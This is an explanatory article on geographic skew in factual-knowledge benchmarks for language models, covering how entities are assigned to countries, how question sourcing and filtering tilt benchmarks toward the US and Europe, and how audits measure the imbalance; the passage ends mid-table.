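# Geographic skew in tests of what language models know, and how to balance it

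## What a knowledge benchmark measures and how an entity is assigned to a country

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of factual questions with known answers. Researchers use it to score how much a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, knows about the world. The questions concern particular people, places, organisations, works and events, most of them from the United States and Europe. This skew in the questions is separate from any difference in how much a model knows about each country, but a single overall score mixes the two.

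One question in SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, asks which Dutch player scored from open play in the football match between the Netherlands and Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The match is the reference entity, the thing the question is about. The fact is the scorer's name, and the makers fixed the reference answer in advance as Wout Weghorst. A model writes its own answer, and a second model compares it with the reference answer and grades it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) lists sample answers for each grade. Weghorst's name is correct, with or without the minutes of his two goals. Virgil van Dijk's name is incorrect, and so is an answer that names Weghorst but hesitantly mentions van Dijk, because hedging does not cancel the contradiction. An answer that admits ignorance or suggests looking the match up online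 is graded "not attempted".

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the same benchmark, turns grades into a score by taking the harmonic mean of the share of all questions the model answered correctly and the share of attempted questions it answered correctly. With 40 correct answers, 40 incorrect ones and 20 refusals out of 100, the shares are 0.40 and 0.50, and the score is 2 × 0.40 × 0.50 / 0.90, or about 0.44.

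Haas and colleagues designed the test for models without search or other tools. A correct answer therefore has to come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. What a model can answer this way is its parametric knowledge. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the fact may not have been in the model's training data. For this reason, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, accepted closed-book questions only if Wikipedia explicitly supported the answer, assuming that every developer trains on Wikipedia. This rule makes it likely that a model was trained on each fact, but not equally often, since one fact may appear in a single short article and another on thousands of pages.

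Wikipedia gives benchmark makers checkable facts and a reason to expect that models have seen them. Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024), in *Wikimedia data for AI*, describe how its text is used at every stage of model development, from the first training run to evaluation, and count more than 300 language editions. Wikidata, its sister project, holds facts in a form that a program can query. Each statement has three parts: an item (Albert Einstein), a property (country of citizenship) and a value (Switzerland). A benchmark maker can request every museum in Peru, or every novelist with a recorded date of birth, and turn the results into questions. Baker and Mahal (2024), in *I have always found the whole area a minefield*, report that volunteers maintain almost 110 million items and over 11,000 properties in Wikidata.

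Both projects also provide the usual estimates of popularity (how well known an entity is), which are page views and the number of language editions that cover the entity. The choice of estimate affects how entities are distributed across countries. *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* (Yu, Ronen and colleagues, 2015) includes only people with articles in more than 25 languages. More than 1,000 soccer players met this requirement, but O. J. Simpson was the only American football player who did. Tom Brady and Peyton Manning did not, despite their prominence in the English edition. The paper also reports an "effective" number of languages, computed from how a person's page views are spread across editions. This number is 30 if the views are divided evenly among 30 editions, and approaches 1 if nearly all of them are in one edition.

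The long tail is the many entities that text rarely mentions. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) found no agreed definition of the term. Some researchers define it by how often a fact occurs in training text, and others by the communities and histories that the text covers poorly. An entity rarely mentioned in the world's text can still be widely known in its own country.

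### Skew in the test and gaps in the model

Composition skew is an uneven distribution of a benchmark's reference entities across countries. A recall gap is a difference in a model's accuracy between questions about different countries or regions. Either can occur without the other, as a hypothetical test of 100 questions about the United States and Kenya shows.

| | Model with equal accuracy (60% on both) | Model with a recall gap (60% and 30%) |
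|---|---|---|
| Balanced test: 50 US, 50 Kenyan questions | 30 US and 30 Kenyan answers correct | 30 US and 15 Kenyan answers correct |
| Skewed test: 90 US, 10 Kenyan questions | 54 US and 6 Kenyan answers correct | 54 US and 3 Kenyan answers correct |

The mix of questions in a test doesn't change how evenly a model's knowledge is spread across countries, but a skewed mix makes gaps harder to detect. Three correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent, so the ten Kenyan questions can barely distinguish the two models.

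A long list of countries doesn't rule out skew either. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) report that *ListQA*, a benchmark of 9,045 questions with lists as answers, includes entities from more than 60 countries. The count would be the same if one country supplied nearly all the questions and each of the others supplied one.

A benchmark also needs to measure the direction of a gap. In *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), a study of what models know about time and place, one of the models tested, Llama3-70B, did best on questions involving African countries and significantly worse on cities in North America and Oceania, contrary to the study's hypothesis that models would do better on Western countries. Results also depend on the language of the question. In *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), eight models performed much better in Western languages but did not always show better knowledge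 of Western countries.

### Which country an entity belongs to

Measuring either quantity requires assigning every question to a country, and the right country is not always obvious. The question about the football match could be assigned to the Netherlands or Argentina, which played it, or to Qatar, which hosted it, and its answer is a Dutchman. Country attribution is the rule for making this assignment, and it usually varies with the type of entity. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia editions describe battles, uses citizenship for people, with affiliations and memberships as a fallback. For places, it uses Wikidata's "country" property, then the larger territory that contains the place. It excludes any entity that still has no confident match. *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* (2025) uses only citizenship for people. A rule could also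 use the place of birth or death, or assign one person to several countries.

These rules can assign the same person to different countries. Albert Einstein is German by birthplace (Ulm) and American by place of death (Princeton). The catalogue entry in literarybibliography.eu's *Albert Einstein* lists seven values for his citizenship: the German Empire, Switzerland, Cisleithania (the Austrian half of Austria-Hungary), the Weimar Republic, the United States, Germany and statelessness. A rule that excludes statelessness and the three states that no longer exist assigns him to Switzerland, the United States and Germany. A rule that instead converts former states into their successors also assigns him to Austria.

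The choice of rule changes which country many people are assigned to. According to the World Economic Forum's *Immigrants have a history of winning Nobel science awards* (2020), 281 science and economics laureates had represented US institutions since 1969, and 87 of them came from abroad. A workplace rule assigns all 281 to the United States, while a birthplace rule removes the 87, almost a third, and adds any American-born laureates who won elsewhere. The proportion is similar worldwide. Scientific American's *Immigration Has Shaped the Lives and Careers* (2025) reports that 63 of this century's 202 laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine left their country of birth before winning. One of them is Omar Yaghi, a US resident and the first Jordanian-born science laureate. The rule can therefore determine whether a small country has any laureates to ask about.

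Even a count of migrants depends on which points in a person's life are compared. Physics World's *more than one quarter of physics nobel laureates are immigrants* counts 51 of 198 laureates as immigrants by comparing each one's country of birth with the country where they died or now live. It excludes David Thouless because he was born in Britain and later returned there, although he did his prize-winning research in the United States.

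Birthplace gives each person one fixed location, and Yu and colleagues chose it for its consistency. Its main fault, which they conceded, is that it ignores where people did the work that made them famous. They asked whether Picasso, Neruda or Hemingway would be as well known without Paris. Citizenship reflects a person's life more closely, but the records are less complete. When Laouenan, Bhargava and colleagues (2022) combined Wikipedia with Wikidata in *A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD*, they gained 2.72 percent new birth dates and 17.16 percent new citizenships. A benchmark maker who relies on one source and discards anyone with no recorded citizenship may therefore lose many people, and there is no reason to expect the losses to be even across countries.

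Companies can also be hard to assign to a single country. *Wikipedia Cultural Diversity Dataset* (2019) lists separate Wikidata properties for headquarters, place of formation and operating area. Unilever has its headquarters in London, so the first property gives Britain. The second arguably gives Britain and the Netherlands, because the company grew out of a merger between a British soap maker and a Dutch margarine maker. The third gives most of the world's countries, since Unilever sells its products there. Works pose the same problem. Wikidata's *country (P17)* includes a warning that the country of a video game is ambiguous, since it may refer to where the developers made the game or where the publisher released it.

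A benchmark that counts entities by country needs a rule for rivers that touch several. The Danube touches ten countries. If it counts once for each, Moldova gets a full entry for less than a kilometre of riverbank. If each country gets a tenth, the river counts only once in the total, but Romania, with a very long stretch, gets no more than Moldova. If the river is assigned to the country of its source, it counts only for Germany. Questions about particular bridges or ports on the Danube avoid this problem, because each usually has one location.

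Former empires make assignment harder. Yu and colleagues place everyone within present-day borders, so a person born in Soviet Moscow counts as Russian. The same method counts the artist Mohammed Racim as Algerian, although Algeria was under French rule when he was born in 1896. *SimpleQA Verified* includes a question about his date of birth. The method fails when the reference entity is the empire itself. The Ottoman Empire, for example, had its capital in what is now Turkey but also included present-day Iraq, Syria and much of the Balkans. Leaving out defunct states would be simple, but it would lose the most data in regions where borders and governments changed often, and those regions may then look less covered than they are.

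Automatic attribution works well on ordinary cases but less well on entities tied to more than one country. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, built a model that assigns countries to articles from Wikidata properties, article categories and links. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Determine evaluation strategy for article-country model*, its developers report that about 97 percent of the assigned countries were right in a random sample of 100 articles, and that the model found about 77 percent of the countries it should have. For a painter who moved from Britain to the United States at the age of eight, the model gave only the United States. For a British diplomat in France it gave only Britain, and for a Canadian film by an Ethiopian director, set in Ethiopia, only Canada. It also attached Vatican City to many Catholic priests who served elsewhere, an error that matters more than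 its frequency suggests because it inflates one small state's total.

### Which countries count as the West

Many studies report one figure for Western countries and another for the rest, but they define "Western" differently. In *Camellia*, a benchmark of cultural bias in Asian languages, Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025) define Western entities as those from Europe, the United States, Canada and Mexico, and acknowledge that leaving out Australia is a limitation. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* also uses Europe and North America to measure Western over-representation. Of about 237,000 people born between 1100 and 1900 in a set of Wikipedia biographies, 77.9 percent lived in those two regions, which held 18.75 percent of the world's population in 1820.

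The World Bank has no Western category. It groups Europe with Central Asia, so France and Uzbekistan are in the same region, and it puts Mexico in Latin America and Australia in East Asia and the Pacific. These regions matter for tests such as WorldBench, which is based on World Bank statistics. Other researchers divide the world into Global North and Global South, usually with Japan and Australia in the North.

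These choices can change a finding even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model answers 70 percent of questions correctly for each of the United States, Germany and Australia, 50 percent for Mexico and for India, and 40 percent for Kenya. Under the definition that Naous and colleagues use, which counts Mexico as Western but not Australia, the three Western countries average 63 percent and the other three 53, a gap of 10 points. If Australia and Mexico trade places, the averages become 70 and 47, and the gap grows to 23. The result for Llama3-70B has the same problem, because the model's weak performance on Oceania is evidence against a Western advantage only if Australia and New Zealand count as Western. Readers can compare the gaps from two studies if both release accuracy for each country, because they can then group the countries in the same way.

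## How entities are chosen and where the skew enters

Benchmark makers usually skew a test towards some countries unintentionally, through their decisions about where to find facts, who writes the questions, and which questions to discard as obscure, poorly sourced, easy or ambiguous. Each decision keeps a larger proportion of entities from some countries than from others. These proportions multiply, so several mild preferences can produce a heavily skewed test.

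### Sources

Some older benchmarks took questions that people had already asked. Natural Questions consists of Google searches and TriviaQA of questions from trivia websites, according to *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (2021). Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy*, linked the people in these questions to Wikidata and compared their nationalities. Among the questions about people, Americans appeared in 59.6 percent of those in Natural Questions and Britons in 15.8 percent. In TriviaQA, Britons appeared in 41.9 percent and Americans in 31.3 percent. In Quizbowl, a set of questions from academic quiz competitions, Americans appeared in 29.7 percent, and French, Italian and German people appeared far more often than in the other two sets. All three sets are in English,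 so language alone doesn't explain the differences. Searchers asked mostly about entertainers, while the quiz writers followed something closer to a university curriculum. That curriculum was still Western, and *Quizbowl* (2019) acknowledges a bias towards American and European topics in literature and history.

Many newer benchmarks rely on Wikipedia, where coverage is also uneven. *The geographically uneven coverage of Wikipedia*, an older study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found that about half of the articles concerned Western and Central Europe. It attributes this partly to the number of European languages on Wikipedia and partly to editors' habit of writing about their own surroundings. A Wikimedia Foundation spokesperson told the news site SciDev.Net, in *African science and tech missing from Wikipedia*, that Africa accounts for about 10 percent of articles but only 2 percent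 of editors, which suggests that people elsewhere wrote many of those articles.

Wikidata has a similar tilt. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, analysed the records of 6.5 million people as of 6 August 2026. Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53 percent of the citizenship statements, against 14 percent of the world's population. Those two figures imply over-representation by a factor of 3.8, although the paper gives 5.5. The most common countries were the United States (9.5 percent), Germany and Japan (6.5 percent each), France (5.8), Indonesia (4.1) and Norway (3.4). Indonesia's share is close to its share of the world's population, while Norway's is roughly fifty times its own. Japan is more over-represented than the United States on this measure, so a single Western total leaves out much of the variation between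 countries.

Only 38 percent of the people had any citizenship statement, and those who did averaged about two. The shares count statements, so a person with several recorded citizenships counts several times. Kronk's tests also showed that the statements are not missing completely at random. The 53 percent figure is therefore a rough guide to what a benchmark maker gets by requesting people with a recorded citizenship, and a less reliable one for everyone on Wikidata.

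*Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 papers on missing or thin content in Wikidata. One of those papers found that the citizenship of the people covered varied with countries' level of development, and by more than readers' demand for information would suggest. The reviewers called the evidence on culture "somewhat ambiguous". Their example was a study of how far American topics have spread through Wikipedia, which Konieczny (2023) describes in *Measuring Americanization* as covering more than 90 million Wikidata items and 40 million articles in 58 languages. According to the review, articles related to Western cultures showed some Americanisation and others did not, and it was unclear how much of the effect came from Wikidata rather than from Wikipedia's text.

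Another study in the review found that Western artists typically had four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks had nine times as many as non-Western ones. The two results are compatible because one concerns American influence and the other concerns the amount of detail about Western art. Ripoll and colleagues also warn that gaps in citizenship, culture and language may be the same phenomenon under different names. The kind of cultural bias and its origin are therefore less certain than the tilt towards the West itself.

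Each question needs a fact as well as an entity, so the amount of detail available about each entity also affects the balance. Suppose a benchmark maker selects 100 Western and 100 non-Western artists, then draws facts about them at random. If the source has four times as many facts per Western artist, roughly four-fifths of the questions will be about Western artists, even though the list of artists was balanced.

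Some Wikidata entries contain almost nothing to ask about. In *SQuIREL*, Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026) scored entries on six features, including how specific their facts are, how many references support them and how many languages describe them. Among oil paintings, 48 percent of the Brazilian entries fell into a group of sparse entries, compared with none of the French ones. They caution that such differences also reflect which outside sources exist and how editors usually describe each type of item. Either way, a test maker who needs a date, a location and a reference for each painting will find them more often for France than for Brazil.

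### Question writers

Question writers choose what to ask about within these sources, and their habits can change the mix in unexpected ways. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions written by "AI trainers", people who produce and check data for its models. The instructions covered each question's form, evidence and difficulty, but not which country it was about. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. The next most common sources were Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias of television series and games (410 questions), and the websites of British universities (154).

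Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA's writers had drawn on a narrow range of pages. Allowing only one question per source page cut the set from 4,326 questions to 3,095. Many of the remaining questions followed a template. SimpleQA had 119 questions about when particular Colombian municipalities were founded, and smaller clusters on vehicle registration codes in India and episodes of the cartoon *South Park*. Haas and colleagues suspected that many of these clusters each came from a single writer who had an incentive to write similar questions, but they couldn't check because OpenAI's release doesn't identify the writers.

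Questions about Colombian municipalities alone made up 2.7 percent of SimpleQA, about four times Colombia's share of the world's population. This composition skew favours a country outside the West, and it came from a template rather than an interest in Colombia as a whole. A model's accuracy on Colombian questions would mostly measure how well it recalls when towns were founded.

For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues reduced the set to 1,000 questions:

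| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| One question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all leading models answered correctly | 1,000 |

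None of these steps counted or balanced countries. "Geography" is one of the topics, but that label covers any question about a place, so a set could meet its quota with questions about Ohio. The revision affected countries only indirectly. Removing similar questions shrank the Colombian cluster, keeping a question about Tipacoque but dropping others about Motavita and Turbo. The rule on crawlers removed 809 questions. Its effect on each country depends on which websites block AI companies, and Haas and colleagues did not break this down by country. The most common sources in the final set were still established encyclopedias, so the revised benchmark is less repetitive but keeps whatever tilt those encyclopedias have.

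### Filters for popularity, evidence, difficulty and names

Test makers often keep only entities above some level of popularity, so that the questions are worth asking and models have had a chance to learn the answers. *We Need a Woman in Music* (2022), a study of how Wikipedia editors set priorities, ranked the 50,000 most viewed articles in the English edition between August 2019 and July 2020. Among articles tied to either the Global North or the Global South, the South's share was between about 16 and 19 percent in the lower levels of the ranking, which run down to 50,000th place. It fell to 9.6 percent in the level that ends at 1,000th place. A strict popularity threshold therefore roughly halves the South's already small share.

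Part of the skew comes from who reads English Wikipedia. *Between News and History* (2022) found that 46 percent of the topics that drew attention there and had a geographic link were based in English-speaking countries, mainly the United States. Choosing entities by their number of language editions instead of page views avoids relying on one group of readers, but it doesn't remove the skew. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* used biographies that all had articles in at least two editions, and more than three-quarters of them were about people in Europe and North America.

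Evidence requirements then narrow the choice further. Wei and colleagues required each SimpleQA question to have a single answer that would not change over time. A second trainer had to reach the same answer independently, and the two trainers' sources had to come from at least two different websites. These rules prevent many errors, but they also exclude a question about a town's founding date if the date appears only on the town government's website, even if that website is reliable.

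Even two sources don't guarantee a correct reference answer. One sample question in SimpleQA Verified asks for the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, and the accepted answers run from 33.7586 to 33.8022. That range is the city's longitude. Its latitude is about 14 degrees south, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. An error like this barely changes the score for a country with hundreds of questions, but it could decide the score for a country with two or three.

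*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) matches 1.7 billion Wikidata statements with supporting passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. After equivalent statements were merged, 68 percent of the facts had some evidence and 52 percent had strong evidence, meaning that the subject's article either links to the right answer or gives it in an infobox, the summary panel beside the text. Requiring strong evidence leaves fewer facts but reduces errors. In a manual check, 97 percent of the matches through links and 94 percent of those in infoboxes were correct, compared with 89 percent of matches to wording elsewhere and 81 percent of weak matches in an article's opening.

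The stricter standard also changed what the facts were about. Geographical features rose from 21.5 to 26.2 percent of the total, because articles on towns and districts usually have standard infoboxes. People fell from 28.4 to 26.1 percent, and creative works from 6.7 to 5.2. Among subjects with map coordinates, the regional shares also shifted:

| Region | Any evidence (%) | Strong evidence (%) | Relative change |
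|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 34.2 | 35.4 | +4% |
| North America | 18.1 | 19.3 | +7% |
| East Asia | 17.0 | 16.4 | −4% |
| South Asia | 8.0 | 7.2 | −10% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 7.0 | 6.4 | −9% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 6.0 | 5.6 | −7% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 5.0 | 4.4 | −12% |
| Oceania | 4.7 | 5.3 | +13% |

These shifts are all small in percentage points, and most of the imbalance existed before the filter. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15 percent of the world's people but started with only 5 percent of the facts. But the comparison probably understates the total effect of requiring evidence, because it excludes facts that had already been dropped for having no evidence at all. Those losses were heaviest in small languages. Where the subject had a usable article, Shen and colleagues found evidence for 79 percent of facts in the largest editions and 36 percent in the smallest.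 The regional figures also omit entities without coordinates, including most people and creative works.

A difficulty filter can push the mix the other way. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models answered it incorrectly. Under such a filter, a larger share of questions survives for countries the models know less about. For example, a model might correctly answer 80 percent of the 90 American questions in a draft and 40 percent of the 10 Kenyan ones. Removing the questions it gets right leaves 18 American and 6 Kenyan questions, which raises Kenya's share from 10 to 25 percent.

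Filtering for difficulty makes the mix of countries more even, but it also hides the model's 40-point recall gap, because the model now scores zero on both countries. A second model that learned from similar text would probably show a smaller gap than it really has. The SimpleQA filter may not improve the mix, because writers whose question was too easy had to write a new one, and they could ask something more obscure about the same country. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Haas and colleagues report the mix of countries before and after filtering, so the size and direction of the effect in these two benchmarks are unknown.

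Finally, a maker may remove names that could refer to more than one entity. This removes more entities from some countries than from others because naming customs differ. More than two-fifths of South Koreans are called Kim, Lee or Park, and many Chinese names that differ in characters look identical in the Latin alphabet. Keeping such names also affects scores. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), models recognised computer scientists with common East Asian names about half as often as those with uniquely spelled names, after allowing for citation counts. A name filter also removes some Western entities, such as the many American towns called Springfield. A maker can often add a detail instead of discarding the entity. One SimpleQA question asks for the full name of "the Colombian soccer player Juan Guzmán born in 1988", which identifies him despite his common name.

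### A worked example

The following invented example applies these filters in turn to three countries with 1,000 notable entities each. Country A is rich and English-speaking. Country B has a large Wikipedia edition in its own language, and Country C has few editors and little material online. The percentages in brackets are the share of remaining entities that pass each filter.

| Step | Country A | Country B | Country C | Shares of A, B and C (%) |
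|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable entities | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 33, 33, 33 |
| Has a Wikidata entry | 900 (90%) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) | 53, 29, 18 |
| Enough page views | 450 (50%) | 200 (40%) | 75 (25%) | 62, 28, 10 |
| Single answer with two sources | 360 (80%) | 140 (70%) | 30 (40%) | 68, 26, 6 |
| At least one model answers wrongly | 180 (50%) | 84 (60%) | 24 (80%) | 63, 29, 8 |
| Unambiguous name | 171 (95%) | 63 (75%) | 18 (75%) | 68, 25, 7 |

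Country A ends with 9.5 times as many entities as Country C, although both started with the same number. That ratio is the product of the ratios at each step: 3 for having an entry, 2 for page views, 2 for sources, 0.625 for difficulty and about 1.27 for names. Only the difficulty filter favours Country C, because the example assumes that models know least about it.

Missing entries are the largest single cause of the skew, but the page-view and source filters have a larger combined effect, reducing C's count fourfold relative to A's. If volunteers wrote an entry for every entity in all three countries and the other rates stayed the same, C's share would rise only from 7 to 16 percent.

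Question writers can change a country's share of the test again. If a writer adds 20 nearly identical questions about the founding dates of towns in Country C, the country's share doubles to 14 percent, but the test covers hardly any more knowledge about it.

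## Which countries existing benchmarks ask about

Few benchmark makers publish a count of their questions by country, so most evidence of skew in the questions comes from audits by other researchers. These audits show that the United States has by far the largest share of questions in popular English-language benchmarks, and that a country's GDP usually predicts its share better than its population does. The figures for small countries are much less certain, because auditors often use software that misses some names and links others to the wrong entity.

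The United States doesn't always come first in benchmarks with published counts by country. *MapEval* (2025), a test of reasoning about maps, has 700 questions on 54 countries. Bangladesh accounts for 132 questions (19 percent), compared with 57 for the United States and 12 for China. Some other question sets cover only one or a few countries by design. *GeoBenchLLM* (2026) reuses one that is entirely about the United States and another that covers the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Greece.

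### How an audit works

An audit usually has five steps:

1. Find the entities that the questions and answers mention.
2. Link each mention to its Wikidata entry.
3. Read the country from the entry, using a rule for country attribution.
4. Divide each country's count by the total to get its share.
5. Compare the shares with a baseline, such as each country's share of the world's population or GDP.

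*Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) illustrates the first steps with the question "Where is the city of Bielefeld?" A program called an entity linker picks out "Bielefeld" and matches it to item Q2112 in Wikidata, which records the city's location. The work is easier when a benchmark lists its sources. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, comes with a Wikipedia article for each question, so an auditor can tell without a linker that "the Queen" in "Did the Queen have any brothers or sisters?" is Elizabeth II.

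Auditors often use one program to mark the names in a sentence and another to link them to entries in a knowledge base. In *Dataset Geography*, Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos (2022) skipped the first program and gave whole sentences to a multilingual linker, which was up to 85 percent accurate. For a sentence saying that Rui Costa from Amadora played for Fiorentina, the linker scored the fragments "Rui" and "Costa" at −1, the full name at 2, Amadora at 3 and Fiorentina at 4.

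That sentence adds two entities to Portugal's count (the player and his town) and one to Italy's (the club). Audits like this count every entity a question mentions, so their country shares can differ from the shares of reference entities.

### Measuring the distance from a baseline

Total variation distance summarises the last step in one number. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

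TVD = ½ × Σ |p − q|

Here p is a country's share of the benchmark, q is its share of the baseline, and the sum runs over all countries. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if no country appears in both the benchmark and the baseline. The formula halves the sum because it counts each misplaced point twice, once for the country that has too much and once for the country that has too little.

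The following invented benchmark covers a world of three countries. All figures are percentages.

| Country | Questions | Population | Difference | GDP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 15 | 30 | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 50 | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| Sum of differences | | | 120 | | 40 |

The distance is 0.60 from population and 0.20 from GDP, so the benchmark's maker would have to replace 60 of every 100 questions to match population but only 20 to match GDP. Readers therefore learn very little from a reported distance unless the auditor names the baseline.

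Some types of entity need their own baseline. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), a study of image captions, compared how captioned mountains were distributed across countries with each country's average elevation. A population baseline would treat a lack of Dutch mountains as skew, even though the Netherlands is mostly flat.

The distance from population also depends on how many entities a benchmark has. Thirty entities can come from at most 30 countries, and more than a fifth of the world's people live outside the 30 most populous countries, so the distance for a benchmark of that size can't fall below about 0.2.

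George Mason University's NLP group also published the results of *Dataset Geography* online, as *Dataset Maps*. The site lists a "Total Variation Distance" for each dataset, but the values are not on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The figure is 11,907 for Natural Questions, the set of Google searches, and 5,004 for SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions that paid workers wrote about Wikipedia articles.

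The site gives no formula, but its values hint at how they were calculated. The figure for Natural Questions is about 2.4 times the one for SQuAD, close to the ratio between their numbers of questions, which suggests that the calculation used counts instead of shares. For TyDi-QA, a set of questions in 11 languages, GMU NLP lists a distance of exactly 0 for Finnish, Japanese, Indonesian and Telugu. Most speakers of each of these languages live in one country, so the calculation probably compared only the countries where people speak the language, and with a single country the distance is always 0. The published values therefore can't be used as distances from the world's population.

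### What the audits found

The other figures on the site are easier to interpret. One is the in-country share, the percentage of entities from countries where the language of the questions is widely spoken. In a simplified example for Spanish, Faisal and colleagues counted 50, 40, 10 and 0 entities from four countries, which together made up 67 percent of the total. Uruguay, the country with none, counts as missing.

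*Dataset Maps*, by Anastasopoulos and Faisal, lists 93 of 243 countries and territories as missing from SQuAD, while GMU NLP lists 49 as missing from Natural Questions. The table also includes the English part of TyDi-QA. "Variance explained" is 0 if a factor doesn't help predict how many entities each country has, and 1 if it predicts the numbers perfectly.

| | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TyDi-QA (English) |
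|---|---|---|---|
| In-country share | 80.1% | 62.7% | 57.3% |
| Countries and territories missing, of 243 | 49 | 93 | 113 |
| Variance explained by GDP | 0.535 | 0.517 | 0.563 |
| Variance explained by population | 0.395 | 0.277 | 0.303 |
| Variance explained by GDP, population and distance | 0.550 | 0.534 | 0.543 |

Faisal and colleagues said Natural Questions represented English speakers well because its questions came from searches around the world. They contrasted it with the English part of TyDi-QA, which under-represented Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. But an in-country share of 80 percent doesn't show balance among English-speaking countries, since the United States could supply most of it. Gor and colleagues had already found Americans in most Natural Questions items about people. The number of missing countries is also a weak measure of balance, because a larger dataset will usually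 cover more countries.

The result for GDP is more consistent. GDP explained more of the variance than population did in all 11 languages of TyDi-QA, including Swahili and Bengali. One exception is the Hausa part of MasakhaNER, a collection of text in African languages, where population explained 0.271 of the variance and GDP explained 0.246. Adding population and geographic distance to GDP hardly changed the prediction in the three English sets, but improved it in several other languages. For Arabic, it raised the variance explained from 0.351 to 0.475. Even in the English sets, almost half of the variation between countries remains unexplained.

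Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, found a similar pattern in five large collections of captioned images. Although these are not knowledge benchmarks, the study is a useful check because it did not use an entity linker. They matched captions against a list of 3,413 names. A country got four points for its name, three for an adjective such as "Japanese" and two for a city. They assigned each caption to the country with the most points, and dropped ties and captions with no match.

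On average, GDP share explained 61 percent of the variance and population share explained 25 percent. The United States had the largest share of assigned captions in four of the five collections, between 13.6 and 21.2 percent. In the fifth, CC12M, Iceland came first with 10.2 percent. Nayeem and Rafiei suggested that repeated content or patterns on particular websites might be responsible. Iceland has only about 400,000 people, so an artefact of this kind is far more likely than a real abundance of pictures.

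The mix of countries also depended on language. In a separate comparison of Wikipedia captions, the American share was 20 percent in English and 8.5 percent in a balanced sample of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The ten largest economies still accounted for more than half of the captions assigned to a country in the balanced sample.

Kraft and colleagues selected 30 popular question-answering and reading-comprehension benchmarks that developers use to evaluate language models. They chose 20 by number of citations and 10 because they often appeared in reports on new models. They read all 30 papers and analysed the content of 20 datasets. Most of the map coordinates they found were around North America and Western Europe. They also gave the leading countries' shares of the locations named in two benchmarks. One of these, StrategyQA, consists of yes/no questions that require several steps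 of reasoning.

| Country | BoolQ | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 56% | 31% |
| United Kingdom | 9% | 15% |
| Canada | 2% | not among the leaders |
| Brazil | not among the leaders | 4% |
| Japan | not among the leaders | 4% |
| Location names in total | 1,850 | 183 |

The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, but its share is roughly 14 times that in BoolQ and 8 times that in StrategyQA. The StrategyQA figure is less precise because it is based on only 183 names. From sampling error alone, the true US share could be between about 24 and 38 percent, and Brazil's 4 percent is only about seven names.

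Few of the makers had tried to prevent such a skew. Only one of the 30 papers described steps to address social representation, and none gave better representation as a reason for building the benchmark. About two-thirds used the words "diverse" or "diversity", but to describe topics, wordings or question types. Four papers mentioned where their question writers or annotators came from or were recruited, and all four named the United States, Canada or North America. Kraft and colleagues couldn't test whether the writers' backgrounds caused the skew, because most papers gave too little information about those backgrounds.

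More recent benchmarks can be at least as concentrated. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledged that 78 percent of the questions in ListQA came from North America, even though the benchmark has a long list of countries.

*AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) counted whole datasets instead of questions. It reviewed 13,462 dataset records from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, and found explicit evidence of a country in only 18.2 percent. The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany accounted for 36.4 percent of the links between datasets and countries, while 39 of 197 countries had none. China and India probably rank so high because the archive covers many languages and tasks. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough data to compare, most datasets about the country came from institutions abroad.

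### American spelling, dates and units

Nayeem and Rafiei also measured how American the writing is in 11 text benchmarks. They searched for American spellings ("color"), dates with the month first, 12-hour times and units such as miles, as well as alternatives such as "colour", "21 April", "19:00" and "kilometres". The American share of the matches ranged from 62.4 percent in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, to 94.4 percent in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

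These percentages cover only text in which one of the forms appears. In TruthfulQA, fewer than 8 percent of the items contain any of them. Spelling also has a large influence, and without it the American forms lose their majority in three of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items with any of the forms (%) | American share, excluding spelling (%) |
|---|---|---|
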